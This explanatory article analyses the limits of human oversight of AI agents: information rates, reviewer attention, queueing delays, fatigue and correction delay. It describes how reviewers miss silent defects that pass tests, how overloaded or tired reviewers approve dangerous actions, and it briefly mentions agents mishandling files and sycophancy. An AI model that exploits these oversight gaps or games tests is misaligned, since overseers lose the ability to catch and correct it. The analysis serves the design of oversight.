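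Even a good encoder is useless unless the receiver can decode its output. In the scheme by Kostina and colleagues, the same bit means "positive" at one step and "still within range" at another, so a controller that lost track of which step it was on would misread everything that followed.

In *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction*, Dubnov (2026) distinguishes three rates that are easy to confuse: how many bits a message could carry, how much information it gives about the receiver's next action, and how fast uncertainty grows in the system. In a simulation of a four-limbed walker, Dubnov found that messages between limbs helped predict what each limb would do after a breakdown, but he didn't treat this as evidence that the messages carried enough information to stabilize the walker. Comparing 10 bits per second with 0.03 is the mistake he warns about,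 because the first is a nominal rate and the second is a requirement.

This form of the theorem is also limited to linear processes, in which doubling the error doubles its effect on the next step. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that for nonlinear systems, holding a process at a point, keeping it within a region and stabilizing it from any starting point are fundamentally different problems. Faults in a company's systems are unlikely to stay linear for long. The figure of 0.03 bits per second is best read as a minimum that almost any supervisor could meet, so it can't show whether supervision is feasible.

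### Summaries can't add information

A reviewer with 20 agents will probably read summaries instead of full logs. The data-processing inequality limits what these can contain. If X is what an agent did, Y is a report on it, and Z is a summary made only from the report, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

A summary can't contain more information about the source than the report it was made from. Suppose a privacy setting is equally likely to be right or wrong, and a report stating which it is is mistaken 10% of the time. The report carries 0.53 bits of information about the setting. If a summarizing tool independently reverses the report's answer another 10% of the time, the summary is mistaken 18% of the time and carries only 0.32 bits. A perfect tool would preserve all 0.53 bits but couldn't recover the other 0.47, however intelligent it was.

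The limit applies only if the summary has no other access to the source. A tool that goes back and inspects the setting makes a new observation, so it can provide more information than the report. A reviewer who only has time to read one page may also learn far more from a good one-page summary than from the first page of a 50-page log, although the summary contains less information than the whole log.

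A summary can also drop a distinction that matters. Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, studies a sender that can distinguish more situations than its receiver. If an AI system distinguishes five situations that call for different actions and its overseer distinguishes only two, one of the overseer's categories must contain at least three of the system's. A one-bit message can't separate three things. Below a critical rate, no code can convey all of the sender's intentions. Nixon offers human oversight as an application, but the experiments use eight simulated environments and no people.

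### Learning from limited feedback

Developers also use overseers' feedback to train AI systems, and *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) applies the same reasoning to this training. In its two-stage model, what a person wants (U) leads to an internal judgement (H), which leads to a visible signal (Y) such as a rating. By the data-processing inequality, the rating can't carry more information about what the person wants than either stage lets through. Cao takes the smaller of the two limits as the capacity of the whole channel.

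The lower bound on error uses Fano's inequality, which relates the chance of guessing wrong among M possibilities to the information available. Suppose there are M equally likely targets, and the right action for one is wrong for all the others. If the feedback carries C bits, the learner will act wrongly with a probability of at least

1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M.

For example, a reviewer might have wanted any of 1,024 different things. A rating on a 16-point scale carries at most 4 bits, so a learner using it to guess what the reviewer wanted must be wrong at least half the time. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries at most 1 bit, so the learner must be wrong at least 80% of the time. Reducing the error rate to 10% would take at least 8 bits.

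Cao concludes that adding labels can't lower this floor. This holds in the model only because every example has its own new target, so feedback on other examples gives no information about it. If the reviewer wanted the same thing every time, ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions could identify that target among 1,024 possibilities. People's values probably lie somewhere in between, with general features that are fairly stable and details that depend on the case. The theorem doesn't rule out learning the stable part from many small pieces of feedback.

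The upper bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how much worse a trained system can do on new cases than on its training data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap after training on m examples is at most √((KL + ln(1/δ))/2m), where KL measures how far training has moved the system from its starting assumptions. Cao shows that the expected KL is at most m times the channel capacity, plus some other terms, so the upper and lower bounds both depend on the same capacity.

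This link is weaker than it sounds, because substituting that maximum for KL cancels out the number of examples. The bound on the gap then can't be smaller than √(C/2), where C is in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). For the 4-bit rating, this is about 1.18. The error in Cao's model never exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative however much data there is. The real KL may be much smaller, but a useful bound would then come from that smaller value, not from the capacity limit.

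Cao also assumes that each judgement is independent of the ones before it, which leaves out fatigue and learning. The two bounds apply to the same quantity only if the training data come from the same artificial mixture of targets that the lower bound uses, and the training loss matches the true loss. Cao suggests that once feedback has used up its capacity, further training fits quirks of the channel, which might help explain sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell people what they want to hear. The paper doesn't test this explanation. It leaves others to measure the capacity of human judgement, people's capacity to express their judgements, and the number of targets a learner must tell apart.

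## How much information can a human overseer take in and act on?

People carrying out deliberate tasks process about 10 bits per second, counting only the choices that affect the result. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) bases this figure on a survey of nearly a century of measurements and compares it with the roughly one billion bits per second that the human senses gather. At 10 bits per second, a reviewer can easily deliver verdicts on 20 AI agents but can absorb only a small part of the information those verdicts depend on.

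### From keystrokes to bits

Zheng and Meister's main example is an expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters a word, that is 10 keystrokes a second. With 50 keys to choose from, each keystroke might seem to carry log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. But English is so predictable that a character carries only about 1 bit for someone who knows the text before it. The typist's rate is therefore

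2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

Typists depend on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when they have to type random letters.

The calculation ignores how hard the typist hits each key, because that doesn't change the text. In general, Zheng and Meister calculate the mutual information H(A) − H(A|C), where A is the person's action in a given second and C is the context, including the task itself. They count actions as different only if the difference matters for the task. H(A|C) is zero if the person makes no mistakes.

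To check whether slow fingers explain the low figure, Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, then puts on a blindfold and solves it. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder studied his in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. The order of a shuffled deck of cards contains 226 bits, and a champion memorized it in 12.74 seconds. In *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, The Transmitter's interview with both researchers, Meister concluded that neither the fingers nor the voice is a tight bottleneck, since perception alone runs at about the same rate.

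| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest level | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorizing a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognizing objects within half a second | 30–50 |

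Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives the usual range as five to 20 bits per second, which excludes the values in the last three rows. Some of the spread comes from how bits are counted. The listening figure assumes 160 words a minute at 1 bit per character, while the speaking figure, as Zheng and Meister acknowledge, includes much of the redundancy of language. They consider many of their estimates reliable only to within a factor of two.

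The range for reading is probably too high for a reviewer. It assumes that the eyes take in seven to nine letters every 200 to 250 milliseconds, or about 340 to 540 words a minute. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites 238 words a minute for non-fiction, which is about 20 characters, and so about 20 bits, per second. Speed readers can reach 700 words a minute, but they understand less.

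### Hick's law

The lamp experiment in the table goes back to the British psychologist William Hick, who published it in 1952. Between two and ten lamps lit up in random order, and participants pressed the matching key as fast as they could. Their reaction times rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps. For n equally likely options, Hick's law is usually written as

T = a + b·log₂ n,

where a is the time needed to see the signal and move, and b is the time for each extra bit. At 5 bits per second, b is about 0.2 seconds.

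Going from two options to eight would therefore add only about 0.4 seconds. Ashby's law can require a reviewer to have many different repairs available, and Hick's law suggests that choosing from a longer list adds almost no time once the reviewer knows which repair is right. In Hick's experiment, the lamp showed participants which response was correct, but working out which repair a corrupted database needs can take a reviewer hours.

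### What the figure leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times in 2024 that the estimate of 10 bits per second omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that counting them would make the rate vastly higher. He and Andrew Pruszynski developed the objection in a 2025 comment in *Nature Neuroscience*, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. According to Xie and Alanwar, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought, but that unconscious control of movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of a person's throughput.

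The result also depends on which differences count. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, even if the description covers only 14 groups of joints, with 10 possible positions each, measured 10 times a second. This calculation treats each measurement as independent of the earlier ones. A knee that was bent a tenth of a second ago is probably still bent, so the real information rate would be lower, but it could easily exceed 10 bits per second.

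Zheng and Meister did consider unconscious perception. In one classic experiment, kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and their visual systems partly adapted. Even if the kittens had learned perfectly that lines came only from a 40-degree range instead of the full 180 degrees, they would have gained only about 2 bits (log₂(180/40)). This calculation is a reply to people who think the brain unconsciously stores a huge number of images, but it doesn't address Sauerbrei's point about movement.

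The two sides agree closely enough for the purposes of oversight. Sauerbrei called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, and reading an agent's log is one. The objection would be stronger for someone steering a vehicle by feel.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, calls what the 10 bits measure "task-relevant information flow", the rate at which a person can form and select distinctions and turn them into outcomes. When someone turns one face of a Rubik's cube, the choice of face counts, but the many small finger adjustments don't, because they all serve that choice. Short messages can also have large effects when both parties share a context. A reviewer who types "undo the last three changes" sends very few bits, yet the agent may rewrite a dozen files in response.

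Jiang uses this definition to question whether brain implants would let people communicate much faster. Implants could bypass slow or damaged muscles, but people would still have to form their next intention. Researchers don't know whether the brain forms plans faster than the body can carry them out, because all existing measurements come from people using their bodies in the ordinary way. A reviewer of AI agents would gain less from an implant than most people, because giving verdicts takes very little bandwidth.

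### Verdicts and evidence

Perfect verdicts on all 600 actions an hour carry only about 0.02 bits per second, so a person who can manage 10 bits per second has more than 400 times the necessary capacity. But suppose that judging an action properly means reading 500 words covering the command, the relevant parts of the files it affects and the agent's explanation. At five characters a word and 1 bit a character, that is 2,500 bits. The agents produce a new action every six seconds, so the evidence arrives at a little over 400 bits per second, about 20 times what one reader absorbs.

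One bit per character is an estimate for ordinary English. Repetitive logs probably carry less, and dense code may carry more. The comparison doesn't depend on this estimate, because the ratio is the same when measured in words. The agents generate 300,000 words of evidence an hour, and someone reading at 238 words a minute can read about 14,000 in that time. Reading 500 words takes 2.1 minutes, so the two minutes allowed for a careful review run out before the reviewer finishes reading.

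The reviewer also cannot follow 20 logs side by side. Zheng and Meister point out that when two tasks need a person's attention at the same time, the second has to wait, and that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. No one has yet explained why the brain works this way.

In each review, the reviewer reduces 2,500 bits of evidence to a verdict carrying at most 0.14 bits, a ratio of nearly 18,000 to one. Most of the work is finding the few details that matter, and a faster way to record the verdict would not reduce that work. A reviewer who knew in advance which sentence to read could finish in seconds, which is why later models are mainly about how to choose what to check.

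Real workloads can be just as lopsided. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a software practitioner whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting coding agents. To read all of it in a 40-hour week, the practitioner would have to read a line every 7 to 14 seconds and do nothing else.

Logs of agents' work are also long. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) excluded seven logs of more than 200,000 characters from their analysis of failed runs, saying that neither a human nor a model reads that much in one pass. At 20 characters a second, a person would need nearly three hours to read 200,000 characters. In 72% of the 95 failed runs analysed, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These percentages are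 approximate because an AI model did the annotation, and the study didn't measure how often human reviewers would miss the same evidence. The results still suggest that the clue a reviewer needs is often in the log, though it may be far from the visible damage, since the typical error entered less than a fifth of the way through the run.

### What people find when they take their time

More time per action would presumably help, but it doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will look in the right place. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. The agent wrote correct code for two tasks and code that obviously failed the automatic checks for two others. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions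 warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality, and participants could read the code, test it with their own examples or question the agent for as long as they liked.

They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. (One task had no usable result.) Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got:

| Result of the review | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
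| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example provided | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but missed its meaning | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, participants never tested a specific requirement. One task was to calculate a customer's bill, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example or carefully testing cancelled charges wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance wasn't zero. The difficulty is thinking of this test, which takes a few seconds and gives a single bit as its result.

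Participants seldom realized they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, and average confidence was almost as high for missed defects as for fixed ones. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they succeeded. A manager judging a review might learn more by asking how it compared with the reviewer's usual effort than by asking how confident the reviewer is.

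Participants took 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time went to repairing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped participants catch the defects they missed. Participants who caught the defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably indicate who was reviewing well.

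Better-aimed checks seem to have mattered more than additional ones. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, while the share of tasks in which they went beyond the automatic checks stayed at about 91%. Some of the improvement may reflect practice or suspicion. One participant said that failing a task had made them think there might be a trap.

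A visible failure may have made people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had just six people, so the true difference could easily be smaller. If the effect is real, it is a problem for the reviewer with 20 agents. When 2% of actions are faulty, there are an average of 49 sound actions between faults, and the reviewer would have to stay alert through all of them, even before fatigue set in.

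The experiment used short tasks with planted defects, and success ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so 39% isn't a general detection rate for human reviewers. Participants who called themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and those who called themselves beginners fixed 17%, but the groups had only seven and six people.

Professionals reviewing their own company's code would probably do better than the average participant, but they worry about the same problem. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a survey of 21 coding-agent users, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Thirteen named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern. Experienced developers also take shortcuts that let silent defects through. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they sometimes treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it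 will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests.

These results suggest that the two-minute, error-free review in the running example is optimistic. Silent-defect tasks took participants just under eight minutes on average. If the agents' actions were as hard to judge, a reviewer working at that pace would check fewer than eight of the 600 actions an hour, or 1.3%. The agents commit 12 faults an hour, and with a 39% success rate the reviewer would catch about one every 16 hours, or two eight-hour working days, instead of one every 100 minutes. The comparison is rough, since participants' time included reading the brief and getting the agent to write the code, and many of an agent's actions are simpler to judge than a whole function.

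## What happens when decisions arrive faster than people can review them?

Unreviewed decisions pile up in a queue, and long delays begin well before the reviewer runs out of capacity. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, models this using the arrival rate (λ) and the review rate (μ) from the running example. Utilisation (ρ) is the arrival rate divided by the total review rate. Once ρ reaches 1, the queue grows without limit.

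The reviewer with 20 agents can judge 30 actions an hour, so the company can't send the reviewer all 600. Suppose software holds some actions for approval and lets the rest run, so that only the held actions count towards λ. The question here is how many requests the reviewer can take, not how well the software chooses which actions to hold.

### Delays below full capacity

In the simplest model, requests arrive at random and independently of one another, and review times follow an exponential distribution with an average of two minutes. The average time from a request to its verdict is then 1/(μ − λ), where λ is the rate at which requests arrive and μ is the rate at which the reviewer can work through them.

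| Requests an hour | Utilisation | Average time to a verdict | Average number of open requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes | 1 |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 4 |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 9 |
| 29 | 97% | 1 hour | 29 |

A reviewer who takes exactly two minutes per request could handle 30 an hour without anyone waiting if the requests came exactly two minutes apart. Random requests sometimes come in clusters and sometimes leave the reviewer idle, and the reviewer can't save the idle minutes for the next cluster. A backlog shrinks only at the rate of the spare capacity, μ − λ. If ten extra requests build up during a meeting, a reviewer who gets 15 an hour catches up in 40 minutes, while one who gets 29 an hour needs ten hours.

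Near the limit, small changes to the approval rule can therefore greatly lengthen delays. Holding 4.5% of the agents' actions for approval produces 27 requests an hour. Holding one more action in every 300 produces 29 requests an hour and triples the average delay. These are long-run averages. At 29 requests an hour, the queue would take days of continuous work to stabilize, so a reviewer who started each morning with an empty queue would see shorter delays.

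Uneven review times make waiting worse. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average wait before work on a task begins:

W_q = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time,

where c² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their average. It equals 1 in the table above, which gives a wait of 18 minutes at 27 requests an hour. If every review took exactly two minutes, c² would be 0 and the wait would be nine minutes. If a few requests took far longer than the rest and c² were 5, it would be 54 minutes. Bursts of requests add to this, and AI agents may well produce them, for example when all 20 run into the same broken server.

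### Several reviewers and the Erlang C formula

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposed architecture for enforcing legal and other rules while agents run, applies queueing theory to a team. With c reviewers who share one queue, the average wait is

W_q = P_wait/(cμ − λ).

P_wait is the probability that a new request finds everyone busy. The Erlang C formula, which comes from work on telephone exchanges, gives its value. With a = λ/μ and A = (aᶜ/c!)/(1 − ρ),

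P_wait = A/(A + Σ aᵏ/k!),

where the sum runs from k = 0 to c − 1.

Sharing a queue shortens waits considerably, because somebody is more likely to be free. At 90% utilisation, the average wait is 18 minutes with one reviewer, 8.5 minutes with two and 1.3 minutes with ten. The formula also shows that the earlier estimate of 20 people to review 600 actions an hour was too low. Their utilisation would be exactly 1, and with random arrivals the queue would keep growing. With 21 people the average wait is a minute and a half, and with 22 it is about half a minute.

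Besanson's main conclusion is that a company has to choose its escalation rule (which decisions go to a person) together with its staffing. The rule determines the arrival rate λ, and the wait rises steeply as utilisation approaches 1. Besanson compares the wait with the action's reversibility window, the time within which someone can still undo the action without the cost growing. If the answer comes after that window, a person is formally in the loop but can't do much good.

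One of Besanson's examples is an agent that places purchase orders. Any order of €50,000 or more goes to a manager, and the system refuses it if no answer comes within 600 seconds. Suppose that one manager handles these orders at the running example's rate of 30 an hour. With 24 orders an hour, the average time to a decision is exactly ten minutes, which may look acceptable, but 37% of orders would take longer. Keeping that share to 5% would mean accepting only 12 orders an hour, or 40% of the manager's capacity. If the company lowered the €50,000 threshold and this doubled the orders from 12 to 24, the number that ran out of time would rise about fifteenfold. (The true figures would be somewhat lower, since refused orders leave the queue.)

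Refusing unreviewed decisions by default keeps an overloaded team from approving them by neglect. Besanson points out that allowing them by default would remove oversight when the team was busiest. Refusal also has drawbacks, and it is a poor default where doing nothing is dangerous.

Besanson also lists tightening the escalation rule as a remedy for slow answers, which seems to conflict with the warning that a tighter rule sends more requests. It could work if the rule caught problems early enough that the extra time to undo them outweighed the longer queue. A more convincing suggestion is to tell the agents what the rules are, so that they propose fewer actions that need approval. Besanson argues that halving the arrivals this way can help a saturated queue more than hiring. It lowers utilisation as much as doubling the staff, which for a team of 21 would mean hiring 21 more reviewers.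 For a lone reviewer with 27 requests an hour, a second reviewer would help slightly more, cutting the average time to a verdict to 2.5 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes if requests were halved.

### Can AI relieve an overloaded team?

Companies often give work to AI because their staff already have too much of it. Bartolucci and Vivo work out when this makes an overloaded queue stable. An AI system drafts the work at almost no human cost, a person reviews it, and some errors get past the review and return later as repairs. If r is the review time, p the probability that an error escapes and R the average repair time, the AI route saves human time only if

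r + pR < the time needed to do the task by hand.

In their main example, a task takes an hour by hand. Reviewing the AI's draft takes half an hour, and 15% of drafts need repairs that average about two hours and 20 minutes, so the AI route uses an average of 0.85 hours of attention per task. If a team with one hour of attention available per hour receives 1.1 tasks an hour, it must send at least 61% of them through AI to stop the queue from growing. Above about 1.18 tasks an hour, the queue grows even if every task goes through AI. If repairs averaged three and a half hours, the AI route would use slightly more than an hour per task and make the overload worse, however quickly the drafts appeared.

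The condition is reliable only if the record of repairs is complete. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that if customers, auditors or another department fix the errors that escape review, AI will seem to have created capacity when it has only moved the work.

Waits can be long even when the queue is stable. In the same example, AI tasks vary much more in length than manual ones (c² is 1.25 instead of 0.10), because most need only a review but a few need long repairs. Below about 0.76 tasks an hour, this variation makes the wait longer with AI, even though the average task takes less time. At 0.5 tasks an hour, the wait is 42 minutes with AI and 33 minutes without. Including the task itself, the total is just under 1.6 hours either way, so at this load the variation roughly cancels the time saved. At 0.9 tasks an hour, AI is clearly faster, with a wait of about three hours instead of five.

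Maintainers of open-source software already receive reports of security flaws faster than they can review them. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) writes that AI made it easy to send reports to curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, but each one takes hours to days to assess. The project stopped paying rewards for reports in February 2026, partly because so many were nonsense. Reports then returned in large numbers and were much better, but Stenberg finds that better reports take even longer to assess. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), a former lead of the Go programming language's security team, also considers the bottleneck to be working out which flaws are real.

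### Reviewers who check less when they are busy

The models so far assume that reviewers take as long as they need while the queue grows. A reviewer can also keep the queue short by checking less. Bartolucci and Vivo show that this can be a rational response to congestion, because every minute spent on one draft delays all the others. In their model, the reviewer reads a draft only if the probability that it contains an error is above

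θ/(κK),

where θ is the cost of delaying the rest of the queue, κ is how quickly reviewing removes risk, and K is the loss from an escaped error. A busier queue raises θ. In one calculation with made-up values, risky drafts became more common and the threshold rose from 11% to 33%. The reviewer then let through drafts with almost a one in three chance of containing an error, at a time when more of them needed checking. People describe doing something similar. One participant in a set of interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues admitted to being "more mindless" when rushing to get something done.

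*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who gets worse with each additional check. The simulation uses 125 actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. A software guard scores each action's risk from 0 to 100, lets those below a threshold run, and sends the rest to the reviewer.

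The reviewer makes no mistakes for the first C checks. After that, the probability of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with every check until it reaches 20%. With C = 25, the probability is 60% at the 45th check and 20% from the 65th onwards.

| Checks before fatigue (C) | Escalation rate with least harm | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
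|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating too few actions lets dangerous ones run without review, while escalating too many tires the reviewer, who then approves dangerous actions. Harm is therefore lowest at an intermediate escalation rate. A reviewer who can handle 25 checks before tiring lets through 42% of dangerous actions when the guard escalates 64% of all actions, compared with 57% when it escalates everything.

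As Turan states, this result follows from the assumed curve, and nobody measured it on people. The curve alone implies that a reviewer with C = 25 who checks 125 actions will miss about half of the dangerous ones if they are spread evenly. The idea of a tiring reviewer comes from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), which also uses simulated people but has a different curve, with a warm-up period before the decline. Neither curve includes recovery during a short rest.

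The order of the requests matters too. In Turan's model, extra escalations do harm only when they come before a dangerous action and use up the reviewer's good checks. If the reviewer could review the riskiest requests first, escalating more would never do harm, because even an exhausted reviewer catches 20% of what the guard would have let through. Sorting all the requests is impractical because agents are waiting for answers, but a reviewer could sort whatever is in the queue.

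The labels are uncertain as well. Turan had an AI model judge the same 125 actions in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer, and its judgments in the three roles agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

### Do people follow the curve?

The closest human evidence comes from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The decline fits Turan's model, but the low starting rate doesn't, because the model assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been quick to approve from the start.

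Results from breast cancer screening are very different. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the work of 360 experts who read mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England. Fewer than 1% of the women had a cancer that screening detected, so the experts, like reviewers of AI agents, were looking for something rare. The share of cancers they found didn't change measurably over 200 cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more. False alarms fell, with the experts calling back 4.7% of women for more tests at the start of a session and 3.2% by the 200th case. Their average time per case dropped from 74 seconds to 55.

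Two experts read each woman's mammograms, and for part of the data they read the cases in opposite orders. The call-back rate fell for both as they worked through the pile, so easier cases at the end can't explain the decline. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, which covers about 3 million readings in Norway, reports that the estimated share of cancers found fell slightly, from 88.7% at the tenth case to 87.7% at the sixtieth. On Turan's curve with C = 25, it would have fallen from 100% to 30%.

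Psychologists have believed in a "vigilance decrement" since the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. Many laboratory experiments have found the same effect, but Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies of it in real working conditions. The wartime study found a clear decline, a Norwegian screening study found a small one, and a study of 16 radar operators found none. In the fourth, baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks detected as many planted threats as those who worked for 20 minutes.

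The mammogram readers were specialists who worked at their own pace and had no other task. Permission requests interrupt people doing other work, at a pace set by the agent. People who are otherwise careful may also not see reviewing these requests as part of their job. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

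The content of the requests probably matters more than their total number. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 clinicians who received more than a million computer reminders about recommended care. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. But clinicians with more visits a year didn't accept fewer, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't fall over the following months. These last two results fit poorly with a model in which every check makes the reviewer slightly less reliable. However, acceptance is an imperfect measure because ignoring a reminder is sometimes correct.

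Coding agents' approval requests have the same weakness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often review works.

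The human data don't support a fixed number of checks after which people fail. An expert who controls the pace might check 200 actions as accurately as 20, so escalating more actions to that person would catch more problems. Someone who has to answer frequent, repetitive and obscure requests in the middle of other work may be unreliable from the start and get worse. To know how many actions to escalate, a company would have to measure its own reviewers, for instance by planting harmless test cases among the real requests and recording how many the reviewers catch at different workloads.

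### A limit on the reviewer's load

If load does reduce the quality of review, one remedy is to limit it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes this for institutions that receive large amounts of AI output. Software measures and routes what comes in without judging its content, and people review only what fits in a fixed time budget, however much arrives. If the software predicts how long each item will take, it must leave a margin for underestimates. Urgent items that exceed the limit need a separate route with its own review capacity, or they will form a second queue.

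Suppose the reviewer of the 20 agents gets 30 requests an hour and the company sets the limit at 24. Somebody then has to decide which six requests an hour go to another person, wait for a quieter period or are refused, and the agents behind those requests lose time. *Flow-by-Flow* counts the need for this decision as an advantage, because managers and auditors can examine and dispute it, whereas they can't tell a careless approval from a careful one in the log.

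## What happens when machines act faster than people can respond?

A supervisor who sees every fault and has time to repair them all can still lose control if the repairs arrive too late. This risk depends on the loop delay (τ), the time from when a fault appears to when a human correction takes effect. The delay includes any wait in a queue, but even a reviewer with an empty queue needs time to notice the fault, decide what to do and do it.

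### Why late corrections fail

Suppose one of the 20 agents buys advertising and starts to overspend. It treats the extra sales as a reason to buy more, so the overspending doubles every ten minutes. The reviewer cuts the agent's budget in proportion to the overspending shown on a dashboard.

If each cut to the agent's spending takes effect ten minutes after the figures it is based on, the overspending may have doubled by then, leaving the cut too small. Bigger cuts would compensate, but they would keep taking effect for ten minutes after the overspending had ended. The agent would then spend too little, sell less and cut its own purchases further, so the underspending would grow.

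In the simplest model, the error x follows

dx/dt = g·x(t) − k·x(t − τ),

where g is the error growth rate and k is the strength of the correction. The correction has to outpace the growth, so k must be greater than g. It also must not overshoot. When the error is changing slowly, the corrections that the reviewer has ordered but that haven't yet taken effect add up to about kτ times the error. If kτ is much above 1, more correction is on its way than the error requires. So k has to lie between g and roughly 1/τ, which is possible only if

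gτ < 1.

The upper limit on k is between 1/τ and 1.57/τ, and it falls to 1/τ as gτ approaches 1, so the condition gτ < 1 is exact. Since the doubling time is 0.69/g, the delay must be under about 1.44 doubling times. If a fault doubles every ten minutes, people have about 14 minutes to notice, decide and act.

| Loop delay | Corrections that work, as a share of the observed error per minute |
|---|---|
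| 2 minutes | 6.9% to 74% |
| 5 minutes | 6.9% to 27% |
| 10 minutes | 6.9% to 12% |
| 14 minutes | 6.9% to 7.2% |
| 15 minutes | None |

A reviewer who can respond in two minutes can badly misjudge the size of the correction needed and still succeed. At 14 minutes, success is possible only in theory, so the practical limit is well below that.

A queue can use up most of this time. At 24 requests an hour, a verdict from the reviewer in the running example takes ten minutes on average, and about 24% of verdicts take longer than 14 minutes. More reviewers would shorten the queue, but they wouldn't make a fault easier to notice or understand. The data-rate theorem requires only one bit per doubling time here, but it doesn't account for these delays because it assumes that corrections arrive promptly.

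The condition applies to continuing adjustment. A stop button can work after any delay, provided the agent obeys it and the damage ends when the agent stops. But the fault keeps growing during the delay, and after 14 minutes it is about 2.7 times its original size.

### Prediction

A reviewer who responds to the error's rate of change as well as its size can tolerate a longer delay. In the same model, this raises the limit from gτ < 1 to gτ < 2, or a delay of about 29 minutes in the example.

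Control engineers also compensate for delay with predictors, which derive from a design Otto Smith published in 1957. A predictor starts from the last observation, estimates how much the error has grown since then, and accounts for corrections already on their way. With a perfect model of the process and no new disturbances, it can stabilise the error however long the delay.

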